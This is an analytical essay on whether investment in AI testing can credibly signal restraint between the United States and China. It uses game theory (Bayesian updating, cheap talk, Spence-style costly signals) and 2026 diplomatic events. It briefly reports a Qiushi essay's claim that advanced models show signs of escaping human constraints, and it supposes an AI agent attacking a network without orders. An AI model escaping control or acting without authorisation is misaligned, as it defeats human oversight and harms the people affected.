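# Costly signals and cheap talk in international AI safety commitments: does investment in testing show restraint to rivals?

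## The claim and what it needs to be true

States often want to convince one another of intentions that outsiders cannot observe. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, distinguish two ways of doing this. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified by the listener. A costly signal is an action that is worth its cost only to a state with certain intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes the common example of mobilising troops in a crisis from the international relations literature. Moving an army is expensive, so a government that does it gives its opponent some evidence of how much it cares about the outcome.

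Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument is that if a state invests heavily in testing its AI systems and a rival can check the investment, the rival has good reason to believe that the state is restrained, meaning that it is declining a faster or more dangerous course it could take. A statement of restraint gives the rival no such reason, because a state that planned to take advantage of others would make the same statement.

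Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recommends that governments talk publicly about AI safety. It suggests that investing in safety research, or in the processes and facilities for testing, "may be even more effective" in showing other nations that a state values safe systems under human control. It also concedes that states will not want to share some technical details of their tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also counts large investments in test facilities among the costly signals open to governments. Its definition of a costly signal includes a public promise to test, provided that the government would suffer consequences for breaking it.

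### Two governments that test

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

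China's position is less clear. On 29 June 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, called for faster breakthroughs in AI and for upholding "the bottom line of AI security", according to the English version of Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). That version doesn't mention testing, but Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) quotes a passage from the same meeting on improving the rules for "testing, and certification". Trivium's analysts concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models. Two weeks later, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun to build a common safety test for AI models.

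In a simplified case, two governments each announce that they test their most capable models before release. Each must then decide whether to slow down, which means longer tests and later releases, or to race. Money and time spent on safety can't be spent on performance, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes this as a trade-off between raising the chance of winning and lowering the risk of disaster. Both governments may prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to do so alone. Each therefore needs to know whether the other is the sort of government that would slow down, and the other's announcement is poor evidence of that.

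### Senders, receivers and beliefs

Game theorists model such situations as signalling games. One player, the sender, has private information that the other, the receiver, lacks. The receiver observes the sender's action, revises its beliefs, and then chooses its own action. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) sets the game out this way and calls the private information the sender's type, as is standard. The two types that matter for AI testing are a restrained state, which would hold back if its rival did, and an unrestrained state, which would take advantage if its rival held back. In the US-China case, each government is both a sender and a receiver.

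Treating a government as one sender is a simplification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to test. Private companies add a further complication. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival may well read a company's testing, or its haste, in the same way.

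Before it sees anything, the receiver has a prior belief, that is, a probability that the sender is restrained. Updating means revising that probability in the light of what the sender does, and the standard method is Bayes' rule. Suppose that the prior is 50%. Suppose also that restrained states build a serious testing programme 90% of the time and unrestrained states 30% of the time. Among 100 such rivals the numbers come out like this:

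| | Builds a programme | Builds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Unrestrained | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sixty of the hundred build a programme, and 45 of those sixty are restrained. A receiver that sees a programme should raise its belief that the sender is restrained from 50% to 45/60, or 75%. A receiver that looks and finds none should lower that belief to 5/40, or 12.5%.

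If both types build programmes equally often, at 90% or any other rate, the receiver's belief stays at 50%, whatever the programmes cost. The receiver learns only from the difference between how often each type builds. Game theorists call it separation when the types act differently, so that the receiver can tell them apart, and pooling when they act alike and the receiver learns nothing. The rates of 90% and 30% fall between the two. If unrestrained states built programmes 60% of the time instead of 30%, seeing a programme would raise the belief only to 60%. Cost can produce full separation only if a programme is too expensive for the unrestrained type but affordable for the restrained one.

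Whether a rise to 75% changes a state's behaviour depends on the stakes. Suppose slowing down leaves a state 1 unit better off than racing if its rival is restrained, and 2 units worse off if its rival is not. If the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is restrained, slowing down has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 relative to racing, so it races. At 75%, the value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25, so it slows down. The two options are equally good when the chance is two-thirds.

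The prior matters as much as the signal. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as "low". If an American official who agrees with him starts with a 20% prior that China is restrained, the same testing programme raises that belief only to about 43%, and with the stakes above, the United States still races. The belief would reach two-thirds only if restrained states were eight times as likely as unrestrained ones to build such programmes.

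### What testing consists of

Defence engineers call the whole process testing, evaluation, verification and validation. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* explains that verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification serves what the user wants to do. The article also describes a US military proposal to test the algorithm in four stages: by itself, with human operators, as part of a larger system, and with real users in realistic conditions. Some of this work has to start again whenever the system changes or moves to a new environment.

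With general-purpose models, evaluators try to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do, such as helping someone attack a computer network. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a written policy on evaluating and releasing models, sets points in development when models must be evaluated. It requires strong methods for bringing out hidden abilities, adds open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and compares the results with tiers of risk before a decision to go ahead. All of this takes skilled staff, computing facilities and time, and in a race the delay may be the greatest burden.

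Scharre recounts that the V-22 Osprey tiltrotor aircraft programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre fears that states that believe they are in an AI race will likewise cut testing first and field systems that fail in ways nobody has foreseen.

### The security dilemma

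The security dilemma explains why two states that would both rather be careful can end up racing. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose 1978 definition Scharre uses, observed that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this alone is not a problem for the first state, which may be content to see a rival weaker. It becomes a problem if the rival arms in response, because both may then end up no safer than they began, or worse off. Glaser also holds that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will respond.

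*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that the security dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may satisfy both conditions. Systems that act at machine speed seem to reward whoever moves first. A weapon's capabilities depend on software that observers cannot see, and even an accurate assessment soon goes out of date. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that a state which overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in performance and too little in safety, which raises the danger for everyone.

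Testing has this problem too. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI access to models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Careful evaluators need both to find out what a model can really do. A foreign defence ministry will notice that the same arrangement gives the US government an early look at the most capable models without their full safeguards. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of that summer's American policy, takes roughly this view. It treats testing before release, early access for trusted partners, and purchases by the military and intelligence agencies as parts of a single chain, and it expects other major countries to adjust their policies in response.

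### Three meanings of restraint

Writers on this subject use "restraint" and its near-synonyms for at least three different things, and testing bears on each of them differently.

Scharre's version of the claim is about care, which means avoiding accidents. A careful state does not field systems that malfunction, escape control or fall into the hands of criminals. Testing is directly linked to care in this sense.

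In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development. Testing slows a release, but a state with enough money can test thoroughly and still move faster than anyone else.

Peaceful intent concerns what a state would do with its power. It is what Patell and Guest call restraint, a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy.

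Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, lists four things outsiders should be confident of: that a developer will not cause or enable catastrophe through accident or weak security, that its statements about risk are complete and accurate, that its statements about how people use its technology are too, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. He avoids calling the whole list "safety" because people tend to take the word to mean only preventing accidents. An ordinary testing programme provides evidence mainly on the first item, and none of the four concerns how fast a developer moves.

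### The premises

For investment in testing to reassure a rival, six things have to be true.

1. Talk alone does not suffice. If rivals could simply believe each other, nobody would need to pay for a signal. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* gives one reason for doubt: a competitor may suspect that a warning of danger exaggerates the danger in order to slow it down. The Fudan analysis treats the limits that Washington had set on its own military use of AI as "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". The agreement between Trump and Xi to open a channel on AI safety, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that September, is so far mostly talk as well.

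2. Cost can separate the types. There has to be some price that restrained states will pay and unrestrained states will not.

3. Testing costs the unrestrained type more, measured against what that type gains from being believed. This is less obvious than it sounds. Scharre himself notes that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to want systems that work, so an aggressive state might pay for a good deal of testing with no thought of reassuring anyone.

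4. What testing shows is the restraint that the rival cares about. A government that fears attack will take little comfort from learning that the weapons pointed at it are reliable.

5. The rival can see the testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more in private, but a foreign government cannot update on tests that it does not know about. Opening them to view has its own price. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who blame the failure of arms control treaties largely on a conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets.

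6. The rival reads the testing correctly. CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that officials may misinterpret them when they lack the context to judge a technology. In the numerical example the receiver knew that restrained states build programmes 90% of the time and unrestrained states 30%. No real government has such figures, and one that believes the two rates to be equal will learn nothing from even the most expensive programme.

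## When plain statements between rivals are believable

Cheap talk carries no penalty whether it is true or false, binds no one and cannot be checked, so it can change what happens only by changing what the receiver believes. A government's announcement that it will develop AI responsibly is usually cheap talk. The term excludes test results that outsiders can reproduce and public promises that leaders would suffer for breaking.

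People often rely on cheap talk. If two friends lose each other in a railway station and one texts "I'm at the north exit", the other walks there because the sender has nothing to gain by lying. Between rivals, the sender may benefit if a false message is believed.

Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the receiver ignores every message. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In this one, the sender has no reason to choose its words with care because the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to listen because the sender chooses them carelessly. The results in favour of talk therefore show only that it can carry information.

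### How much a biased sender can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, a sender knows a fact, a receiver acts on what the sender says, and the two disagree somewhat about the best action.

Suppose the United States has found out how dangerous a new kind of model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. It tells China, which then decides how much to slow down. China would like to match its slowdown to the danger, so that a danger of 0.6 calls for a slowdown of 0.6. The United States wants China to slow down by 0.1 more than that, because a slower rival is useful to it in other ways. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between China's slowdown and the slowdown that side wants. China knows that the United States wants the extra 0.1.

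If China took precise figures at face value, the United States would add 0.1 to each of them. China would expect this and subtract 0.1, so precise reports cannot remain credible, but vague ones can. With a gap of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "minor" for dangers below 0.3 and "serious" for dangers above 0.3. China responds to each message with a slowdown equal to the average danger in its range, 0.15 or 0.65. An American government that has found a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a slowdown of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers the smaller slowdown if the danger is below 0.3 and the larger one if it is above, so it reports truthfully in both cases.

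In general, if the gap between the two sides' wishes is *b*, the sender can distinguish *N* levels, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Gap between the two sides' wishes (*b*) | Levels of danger the sender can convey |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (the message conveys nothing) |

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes this kind of bias when it raises the suspicion that a competitor's warning exaggerates the danger. Crawford and Sobel, however, assume one perfectly informed sender, one exchange, and a receiver that knows exactly how biased the sender is. Governments don't know exactly how biased their rivals are.

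The gap also depends on the subject. Washington and Beijing may be far apart on how fast China should develop AI but close on whether a cyberattack by a runaway program should start a war. They could then believe each other's statements about such an attack but not about the pace of China's AI development.

### A promise of restraint in three games

To judge whether a promise is believable, the receiver has to ask whether the sender would want to keep it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains two tests. A promise is self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the receiver believed it and acted on that belief. It is self-signalling if the sender would want the receiver to believe it only when it was true.

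In each game below, two states simultaneously choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each state gets 4 if both restrain, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone restrains. Only the payoff for racing alone differs between the games. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

**Racing alone pays 5 (the prisoner's dilemma)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Sender restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
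| Sender races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives each side a higher payoff here whatever the other side does. A rival that believes "we will restrain" still races, because it gets 5 from racing and 4 from restraining. The sender also has no reason to keep its word, so the promise fails both tests.

**Racing alone pays 3 (Aumann's objection)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Sender restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
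| Sender races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose each state prefers to restrain if the other does. A rival that believes the sender's promise will restrain, and the sender will then want to restrain too, so the promise is self-committing. But as Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), a sender that plans to race out of fear would make the same promise. It gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it also wants to be believed. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise and falls back on its prior belief. As in the earlier example, the rival gains 1 by restraining if the sender restrains and loses 2 if the sender races, so it will restrain only if it thinks the sender is at least two-thirds likely to restrain.

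**Racing alone pays 1 (the promise is credible)**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Sender restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Sender races | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

A sender that means to race now prefers that its rival race too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. It has no reason to persuade its rival to hold back, so the promise passes both tests. Real races like this are hard to find. One possible example is a government that can justify an unpopular crash programme to its public only while a foreign rival is running one too.

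Aumann may have been too pessimistic about people. Gary Charness tested his objection with students playing for money in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). When players sent their message before choosing an action, most pairs reached the outcome that was best for both, even though a player who planned to defect would have sent the same message. When players chose first and then sent the message, cooperation dropped sharply. The order shouldn't matter by Aumann's logic, but it seems to affect what people do, perhaps because someone who says "I'll cooperate" before deciding finds it natural to follow through. This may not apply as well to foreign ministries, which may be less naive than students and have more at stake.

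The reward for racing alone is 5 for an unrestrained state and 3 or less for a restrained one, and neither state knows the other's rewards. The reward may be far above 5 for a government that believes the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on others without serious risk. It may be much lower for a government that believes a hurried race could end in a catastrophe for everyone, including itself. A state's beliefs about the technology are therefore part of its type, and talk that changed those beliefs could change the rewards in the game.

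### The case for talk

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) gives the most encouraging result. In its model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and each privately knows how inclined it is to arm. Each state would almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain if the states cannot talk.

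The race spreads because governments fear meeting a rival that is racing. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, any two of which might face each other, ten will race regardless. The other ninety would prefer not to race, but thirty of them will if they see more than a 5% chance of meeting a racing rival, another thirty if that chance exceeds 25%, and the last thirty if it exceeds 50%. The ten certain racers create a 10% risk, so the first thirty race too. That raises the risk to 40%, which makes the second thirty race, and then to 70%, which makes the last thirty race.

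Talk can stop fear from spreading this way. If the nervous thirty openly announce that they are arming, the remaining seventy contain only ten racers, a risk of 14%. That is under 25%, so the other sixty can hold back when they meet each other. Baliga and Sjöström proved that messages can sort states in a similar way and bring the probability of an arms race close to zero, provided that few enough states are certain to race. If thirty governments were certain to race and ten were nervous, the risk among those who sounded friendly would be 30 in 90, or 33%, and fear would spread as before.

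Aumann's objection applies to their model, since every state there wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do. Talk still helps because states want different things from a message. A state bent on arming cares only about making its rival less likely to arm. A peaceful but frightened state also wants to know what its rival will do, and may give up some goodwill to find out. The aggressive state will still choose whichever message makes its rival least likely to arm, so a friendly message never rules out an aggressive sender.

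In *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and a later book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Anne Sartori argues that governments usually tell the truth in disputes because others are less likely to believe a government they have caught bluffing before. Her argument holds only if the same governments meet repeatedly, care about later disputes, and eventually discover each other's bluffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state's incentive to keep its promise depends on the chance that cheating is discovered. Suppose the two states play repeatedly, each round matters half as much as the one before, and cooperation ends for good once one side catches the other racing in secret. All the later rounds together then matter as much as the present one. A state that breaks its promise gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and, if discovered, loses 2 later (2 instead of 4 in each round). It therefore benefits from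 cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%, and secret AI projects might well be that hard to detect. If a state expected this round to settle the contest for good, future losses would not deter it from cheating.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022), by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, leaves beliefs out altogether. It presents an evolutionary model of unenforced agreements on responsible AI development. Actors in a group either comply, at some sacrifice, or don't, and if too few comply, everyone risks losing what they have. Actors tend to copy those who do well, with some randomness. Compliance is most likely in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice, and when everyone thinks failure is likely to be disastrous. The model assumes that actors are alike and learn by imitation, which fits a population of companies better than two superpowers. A pact between the United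 States and China would involve the smallest possible group, but compliance would require a large sacrifice, and the two governments don't clearly agree on the risk.

### What Washington and Beijing told each other in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to the summer of 2026. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next American president. Sartori's argument depends on the same players meeting again, but the American officials in charge may change every four years.

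Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The summit produced no signed text on AI, according to the technology news site TNW. Beijing presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington had issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society.

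Former American officials defended the dialogue that July, saying it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a sensible reason to attend, but it also gives the Chinese delegation a reason to say little.

The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then travelled to Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

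*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the American use of "super intelligence". The similarity at least shows that the two sides had negotiated something. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

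Of everything the two governments announced in 2026, the channel is the most likely to be useful as plain talk. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network without orders, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the gap between their interests is small. It isn't zero, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Even if the channel worked perfectly for accidents, neither side would learn from it whether the other means to slow down.

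Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed testing more directly in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide". Such an exchange could teach each side something about how competent the other's testers are, depending on which methods they can safely share. But a government can describe an excellent method without using it, so the exchange by itself would not show that either side tests its own models before release.

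### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on basic safety measures for AI. It quoted Trump telling NBC that it was good "to have at least minimum guardrails" and that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Trump's more general statement to Fox News, that both he and Xi favoured rules for AI, has firmer support. Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026) carried it in a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, and News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) noted that Reuters had reported the same interview.

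The Chinese account was more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions no guardrails or new rules. When two governments describe the same meeting so differently, a promise that appears in only one account does not commit either of them.

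The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

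This promise is fairly believable because generals and political leaders have their own reasons to keep control of major operations, whether their government is aggressive or peaceful. But if both types of government would keep the promise anyway, a rival can rely on it without learning which type it is dealing with. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons has the same limit. It may lower the risk of accidental war, but it isn't evidence of restraint in general.

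On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and the restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese users rent computing power (Reuters, in AsiaOne). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, nonetheless describes a hug at the airport and an upbeat meeting.

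A careful government that distrusted China might also impose the curbs, so they do not show that the United States is unrestrained. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But the curbs fit Aumann's objection closely. A state that means to race wants its rival to slow down, and to Beijing, a state that recommends guardrails while restricting its rival's access to chips looks much like a state that means to race. China's own record lets the United States suspect China in turn, because a country that is behind in chips would gain if the leader slowed down, whatever its own plans.

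Trump's remarks about winning are also talk, but they suggest competition rather than restraint. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Taken literally, this describes the prisoner's dilemma, or something worse. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI's value in global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. News Made Clear, citing AFP, reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump also told a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

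A Chinese official could find support in these statements for almost any view of American intentions. The statements also put little of Trump's or Xi's reputation for honesty at risk, because nobody can show that a leader has broken a guardrail that was never defined. The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Adding a list of incidents that each side must report would make the September agreement more informative than another general statement would, because each government could then notice when the other failed to report one.

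### Promises that others have checked

Companies have made more specific promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments from 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

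The scores cover only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without saying so. Companies also have the best reasons to stay silent when the subject is security. A foreign government is similarly unsure whether a rival has broken a promise or kept it privately.

The pledges from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 were easier to check, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By December 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list included none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve out of 20 is poor for a promise that takes little more than writing a document, but it is better than nothing, and several of the companies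 had no such policy before the summit.

Two sides can disagree about whether even a specific promise was kept. In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, because it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of safety testing only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Rival governments will find it harder to agree than a company and legislators from friendly countries.

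The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Their absence could mean that they treat even weak promises as binding, since they would have lost nothing by signing an empty one, but it could equally reflect Trump's dislike of international regulation or ordinary diplomatic rivalry.

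### Words for a domestic audience

Rivals often trust what a government tells its own people more than what it tells foreigners. In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

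In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a sender who would lie to one listener in private may tell the truth in public, because the lie would bring an unwanted response from another listener. A second audience can also prevent honest communication with the first that would have been possible in private.

Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership wants. If the leadership meant to race without regard to danger, telling those officials that AI might destroy humanity could lead some of them to delay projects or tighten rules. A false warning could therefore hinder the leadership's own plans, which a friendly sentence to Trump would not do. This is the best reason for an American analyst to take the essay seriously.

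There are also reasons for doubt. Beijing knows that foreign analysts read *Qiushi*, and an essay on global governance suits its wish for a larger role in writing global rules. The party may also want to justify tighter control over its own technology companies. And a belief that AI is dangerous doesn't determine how a state will act, since some people who hold it conclude that they should build advanced AI before their rivals do. Trump's domestic remarks are also hard to interpret, because when he talks about winning he may be revealing his plans or reassuring investors and voters.

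Suppose an American analyst thinks that a restrained Chinese leadership would publish such an essay 60% of the time and an unrestrained one 40% of the time. If the analyst starts at even odds, the essay should raise their belief in Chinese restraint to 60%. With the stakes used above, slowing down becomes worthwhile only at two-thirds. Party instructions that Beijing never meant foreigners to see would be stronger evidence, if the analyst could be sure they were not planted.

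## What makes an expensive action informative

A government whose words don't convince its rival can spend money or accept delay instead. But spending a lot is not enough to be convincing. Economists worked out in the 1970s what makes spending convincing, when they asked how employers choose among applicants whose abilities they cannot see.

### Spence's job market

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer hiring from two groups of workers. Each member of one group produces 1 unit of value, and each member of the other produces 2. The employer cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to and can see only how much education they have. In this example, education does not make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the more productive workers half as much as it costs the others.

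Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 to gain 1, so he does. The employer then finds that its educated workers do produce more, which confirms its initial belief. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1 everyone studies, and above 2 nobody does.

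Spence called it a critical assumption that education is more costly for less productive workers. If it were equally costly for everyone, all workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. He counted time and mental effort as costs along with money, so the delay that testing adds before an AI release also counts.

Spence (1981) later stated the condition in general form in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*. The education requirement must lie between two values, each found by dividing the rise in pay by one group's cost per unit of education. This reasoning does not depend on jobs or schools.

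### The separation condition

Let *x* be the size of a state's testing programme, *c* its cost per unit, and *b* the value to the state of being believed to be restrained. Subscripts R and U mark the restrained and unrestrained types. Suppose the rival trusts any state whose programme reaches *x* and distrusts the rest.

A restrained state will build the programme if it gains at least as much as it spends, so *b*<sub>R</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>R</sub>*x*. An unrestrained state will stay out if the programme would cost at least as much as it brings in, so *c*<sub>U</sub>*x* ≥ *b*<sub>U</sub>. Dividing each by the cost per unit and putting them together gives the separation condition:

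*b*<sub>U</sub>/*c*<sub>U</sub> ≤ *x* ≤ *b*<sub>R</sub>/*c*<sub>R</sub>

As a base case, suppose the rival's trust is worth 10 to both a restrained and an unrestrained state, and each unit of testing costs the restrained state 1 and the unrestrained state 3. The unrestrained state breaks even at about 3.33 units (10/3) and the restrained state at 10. Only the restrained state gains from a programme between those sizes, so the rival can tell the two apart by whether they run one.

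| Size of programme | Restrained state's net gain | Unrestrained state's net gain | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +8 | +4 | Both |
| 5 | +5 | −5 | Restrained only |
| 8 | +2 | −14 | Restrained only |
| 12 | −2 | −26 | Neither |

Now suppose a unit costs both types 1. Both gain from any programme smaller than 10 units, lose from any larger one, and are indifferent at exactly 10, so no programme strictly separates them. Raising the cost of testing equally for both types doesn't help. If a unit cost each of them 100, both would be willing to build up to a tenth of a unit, and the rival would still learn nothing.

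The benefits matter as well as the costs. A range of values can meet the condition only if *c*<sub>U</sub>/*c*<sub>R</sub> is larger than *b*<sub>U</sub>/*b*<sub>R</sub>. In the base case, the first ratio is 3 and the second is 1. If the rival's trust were worth 30 to the unrestrained state and still 10 to the restrained one, both ratios would be 3 and the range would shrink to a single point at 10 units. Patell and Guest argue that money spent in advance fails as a signal for a similar reason when a state expects a decisive strategic advantage.

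The costs in the condition also differ from budget figures. Spence counted any side benefits of education, such as social status, as part of the worker's reward. Similarly, a state whose systems work better after testing recovers part of its spending, so its true *c* is lower than the amount it spent. *c*<sub>U</sub> is the cost of the cheapest programme that the rival would accept as genuine. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, or how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

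### How much is enough

Programmes of many sizes can satisfy the separation condition, just as Spence found that many educational requirements could separate workers in his job market. Raising the requirement hurt the better workers and left the others unaffected, without giving the employer any more information. In the base case, the restrained state has a net gain of 6 if the rival looks for 4 units, but only 1 if it looks for 9. The extra 5 units may make the systems safer, but the rival learns nothing more from them about the state's type.

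A restrained state can do worse by investing too little than by investing nothing. If the rival looks for 5 units, a restrained state that builds 3 has wasted its money, because the rival treats it like a state that built none. Governments could try to agree on the standard through talks, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects might help. But an unrestrained state would argue for a standard below 3.33 units, which it could afford to meet, so a rival has reason to be wary of any state that argues for a low one.

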